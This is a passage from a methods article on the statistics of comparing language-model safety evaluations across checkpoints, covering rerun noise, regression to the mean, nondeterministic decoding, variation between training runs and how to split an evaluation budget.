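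An evaluator can find out how much of a flip rate is noise by running each checkpoint twice. For one item, the expected rerun flip rate is 2*p*ᴬ(1 − *p*ᴬ) at the earlier stage and 2*p*ᴮ(1 − *p*ᴮ) at the later one. Between the stages, it is *p*ᴬ(1 − *p*ᴮ) + *p*ᴮ(1 − *p*ᴬ). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the rate between stages leaves (*p*ᴮ − *p*ᴬ)². Averaged over items,

flip rate between stages − average rerun flip rate = average of (*p*ᴮ − *p*ᴬ)².

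An excess of 1 percentage point could mean that the chance of an unsafe response moved by 10 points on every item, up on some and down on others, or that 1% of items switched completely between always safe and always unsafe. Because the calculation squares each item's change, increases and decreases don't cancel. It can therefore detect opposite changes when the average stays flat, even if the evaluator doesn't know how to group the items. It assumes that reruns differ only by independent random variation on each item. If nothing had changed in the invented example, the excess would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the calculation could easily miss modest changes.

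### Regression to the mean

Grouping requests by their label after SFT creates apparent cancellation even when the model has not changed. In the earlier example, about 78 of the 156 uncertain requests happen to get an unsafe response after SFT. Together with the 42 requests that always get one, they make up the 120 that look unsafe. At the next evaluation, about half of the 78 get a safe response, so the group's unsafe rate falls from 100% to 67.5%.

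Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When items are picked for their extreme results, those results are partly due to luck, which does not carry over to the next measurement.

The remedy is to group the requests using one set of responses and measure the change using another. The evaluator runs the SFT checkpoint twice, groups the requests by their labels in the first run, and uses the second run as the baseline. In the example, the group of 120 would have an unsafe rate of about 67.5% both in the second SFT run and after DPO, so the false improvement would disappear. Grouping by features fixed in advance, such as the harm category, avoids the problem without a second run.

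Selecting the best of many checkpoints causes the same problem. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) optimized a safety instruction that the model reads before each user request. One of their methods produced 65 versions that reduced both unsafe responses and over-refusals on the prompts used for selection, but only 31 of them reduced both on new prompts. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the drop, though 10 of 11 versions from two other methods did reduce both on new prompts.

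### Running the same checkpoint twice

Greedy decoding can give different responses to the same prompt, although in theory it should give the same one every time. A GPU adds numbers in an order that depends on which other requests it is processing, and the order affects rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response then continues from a different token.

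Latif and colleagues evaluated OLMo 3 Instruct-SFT twice with greedy decoding and got identical text for only 63% of SORRY-Bench prompts. The unsafe rate was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other, or 13 and 17 responses out of 436. On AILuminate, the rates were 4.8% and 5.4%. When they sampled responses at temperatures of 0.3 to 1.0, the SORRY-Bench rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.1%, so greedy decoding did not make the average noticeably more stable.

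The differences were larger for VibeThinker-3B, the model that Latif and colleagues tried to make safer. In one greedy evaluation of 200 harmful prompts, the GRPO version gave 20 unsafe responses and the original gave 14. This difference of +3.0 percentage points suggested that GRPO had made the model less safe. In another evaluation of the same checkpoints with the same recorded settings, the difference was −5.5 points, which suggested that GRPO had made the model much safer. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the difference was close to zero.

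A swing of 8.5 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which is large even for two independent sets of responses. It is also the most striking of several comparisons, so it probably overstates the usual noise.

Latif and colleagues also had the judge grade the saved responses from the second evaluation five more times. It gave the same label every time in 98.7% of cases, and by majority vote GRPO still looked 4.5 points safer. Repeated grading could not correct the result because most of the noise came from the responses.

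To judge the size of the changes from running fewer experts, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven unmodified models four times in each of three framings, shuffling the order of the prompts. Across these 84 comparisons, the unsafe rate never changed by more than 2.75 points, or 13 of 472 responses. Running fewer experts under the first adversarial framing led to significant rises of 6.6 to 18.4 points, well above that maximum.

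The maximum over many models is a crude standard, since an unsafe rate near 50% can vary more by chance than one near zero. The reruns also show that an equivalence test can fail when nothing has changed. For a rerun that differed by 2.75 points, the 90% interval would extend beyond the study's 3-point margin.

### A significant result that reversed

A large test mostly averages out noise that is independent from item to item, but not a shift that affects a whole execution. Al Hamidi, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found such a shift in *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA*, a study of accuracy, not safety. They compared two versions of an AI agent that answers questions about videos by calling tools such as speech transcription and web search. Both versions used GPT-4o, and one had five extra tools that combined the basic ones.

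Both versions answered the same 1,283 questions, and the whole comparison was then repeated with the same prompts, tools and scoring. The difference is reported in percentage points with its 95% interval.

| | First execution | Second execution |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tools | 60.80% | 65.55% |
| With extra tools | 68.12% | 61.50% |
| Difference | +7.33 (+4.83 to +9.90) | −4.05 (−6.39 to −1.79) |

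Each execution gives a clear, significant result, but the two results contradict each other. The difference also changed sign in all 11 subgroups that Al Hamidi and colleagues examined, which covered question format, difficulty, video length, and whether the answer depended on images or speech. On hard questions, for instance, it went from +9.39 to −3.64 points. Agreement between subgroups within a single execution therefore isn't strong confirmation of its result. The subgroups are different ways of dividing the same set of answers, so a shift that affects the whole execution can appear in all of them.

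Independent random variation on each question cannot explain the reversal. Between executions, about 21% of the labels flipped for the basic version and 23% for the version with extra tools. If each flip had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, each version's accuracy would typically have changed by about 1.3 points. Instead, it rose by 4.75 points for the basic version and fell by 6.63 points for the version with extra tools. Something that affected many questions at once must have differed, but Al Hamidi and colleagues could not identify it. A single judge scored the responses from both executions together, which rules out a change in the judge. The researchers did not control the provider's servers or the external tools.

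The flip counts also give little evidence that the extra tools had a lasting effect. The two versions got different labels on 21.2% of questions in one execution and 18.2% in the other, an average of 19.7%. Between executions, each version's own labels changed on an average of 22.1% of questions. The excess over the rerun flip rate is therefore slightly negative, although the calculation's assumption does not hold exactly because of the execution-wide shift.

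Two runs are enough to reveal this kind of problem but not to estimate its usual size. The average difference is +1.6 points, and a 95% interval based on the two results would extend from about −71 to +74. Agents that depend on outside services are probably more prone to such shifts than a checkpoint run on the evaluator's own hardware.

### Five training runs

Repeating a training run takes far more compute than repeating an evaluation, and few researchers do it. Glass and colleagues repeated one of their conditions five times, applying reinforcement learning to a version of Qwen3-14B whose weights they had edited. All five runs started from the same checkpoint and differed only in the training's random state. The resulting models refused 13, 14, 15, 15 and 16 of the same 100 harmful prompts.

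The standard deviation between runs was 1.1 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the sampling error for a refusal rate of about 15% is roughly 3.5 points, about three times as large. In this experiment, the choice of prompts added more uncertainty than the choice of seed.

Glass and colleagues conclude that variation between runs is small relative to the effects they report. They based this on reinforcement learning runs that barely changed the model's refusal rate from its initial 12%, so the runs had little opportunity to diverge. SFT raised the same model's rate from 12% to 86%, but they did not repeat that run. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation. If the rates are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3 points.

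Even 1.1 points of variation between training runs would matter in the invented example, where the net change between the two checkpoints has a standard error of 0.88 points. For a claim about what DPO usually does, the standard error would be √(0.88² + 1.1²), or about 1.41 points, and the 95% interval would widen from (−1.5, +1.9) to about (−2.6, +3.0). A researcher claiming that a training method leaves safety unchanged must include this variation, but a developer deciding whether to release one particular checkpoint can ignore it because users will only encounter that checkpoint.

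### Intervals over responses, prompts and runs

The experiment with five training runs can produce two quite different intervals. The variation between runs gives a 95% interval of about 13.2% to 16.0% for the average refusal rate, which describes what further training runs would do on the same 100 prompts. In the main results, Glass and colleagues report a 14% refusal rate for this condition, with an interval over prompts of 8% to 21%. This second interval describes how one trained model would respond to other prompts of the same kind.

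Dherin and colleagues tested safety instructions on the small open model Gemma 3 1B, using a fixed set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. For each instruction, they collected five complete sets of responses and labeled each response by majority vote over five passes of the same judge. For each set, they calculated the change from the original instruction, then used a t-distribution to compute a 95% confidence interval from the five changes. For their strongest version, the unsafe rate fell by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 6.7.

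This interval shows how much the fall would vary with new responses to the same prompts, but not with new prompts. If a new instruction turned 4 of the 100 harmful prompts from always unsafe to always safe and had no other effect, all five sets would show a fall of exactly 4 points, and the interval over responses would have zero width. But the exact McNemar test on those four flips gives p = 0.125, which is weak evidence of a fall in the wider population of prompts.

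The evaluator can get an interval over prompts from the same data by averaging each prompt's five responses and bootstrapping the prompts. This interval is better for most safety claims, and it already includes the noise in the responses.

### Spending a fixed budget

If the budget is limited, a good first step is to evaluate both checkpoints again on the same items. The average rerun flip rate estimates the response variance *S*. When the net change is small, the excess flip rate between stages estimates the item variance *I*. The evaluator can use both estimates to decide whether to add items or sample more responses per item.

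For example, suppose that half of the 7.8% flip rate in the invented example is rerun noise and half is real change, so *I* and *S* are both 0.039. Suppose also that the standard deviation between training runs is 1.1 points and the evaluator can collect 4,000 responses at each stage. The standard errors below are in percentage points.

| Items | Responses per item | Training runs | Error for one pair of checkpoints | Error for the training method |
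|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4, one from each run | 4 | – | 0.9 |
| 4,000 | 1, with items split between runs | 4 | – | 0.7 |

If new items cost nothing to write, one response to each of many items is the most precise choice. Good test prompts do take time to write and check, however. If a new item costs *w* and one more response at each stage costs *r*, the best number of responses per item is

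*K* = √((*S*/*I*) × (*w*/*r*)).

If *S* equals *I* and an item costs 16 times as much as a pair of responses, the evaluator should collect four responses per item at each stage. An evaluator limited to a fixed benchmark, such as SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts, can only add responses, which helps until *S*/*K* is small compared with *I*.

Neither of these reduces the training-run term. With one run, the standard error for the training method stays above 1.1 points however many items the test contains. Testing each of four runs on a different 1,000 items gives the most precise average. Testing all four on the same 1,000 items is somewhat less precise but shows whether responses to the same requests become less safe in every run, which is more useful when opposite changes may be canceling out. A developer who can do only one run should limit the claim to that checkpoint.
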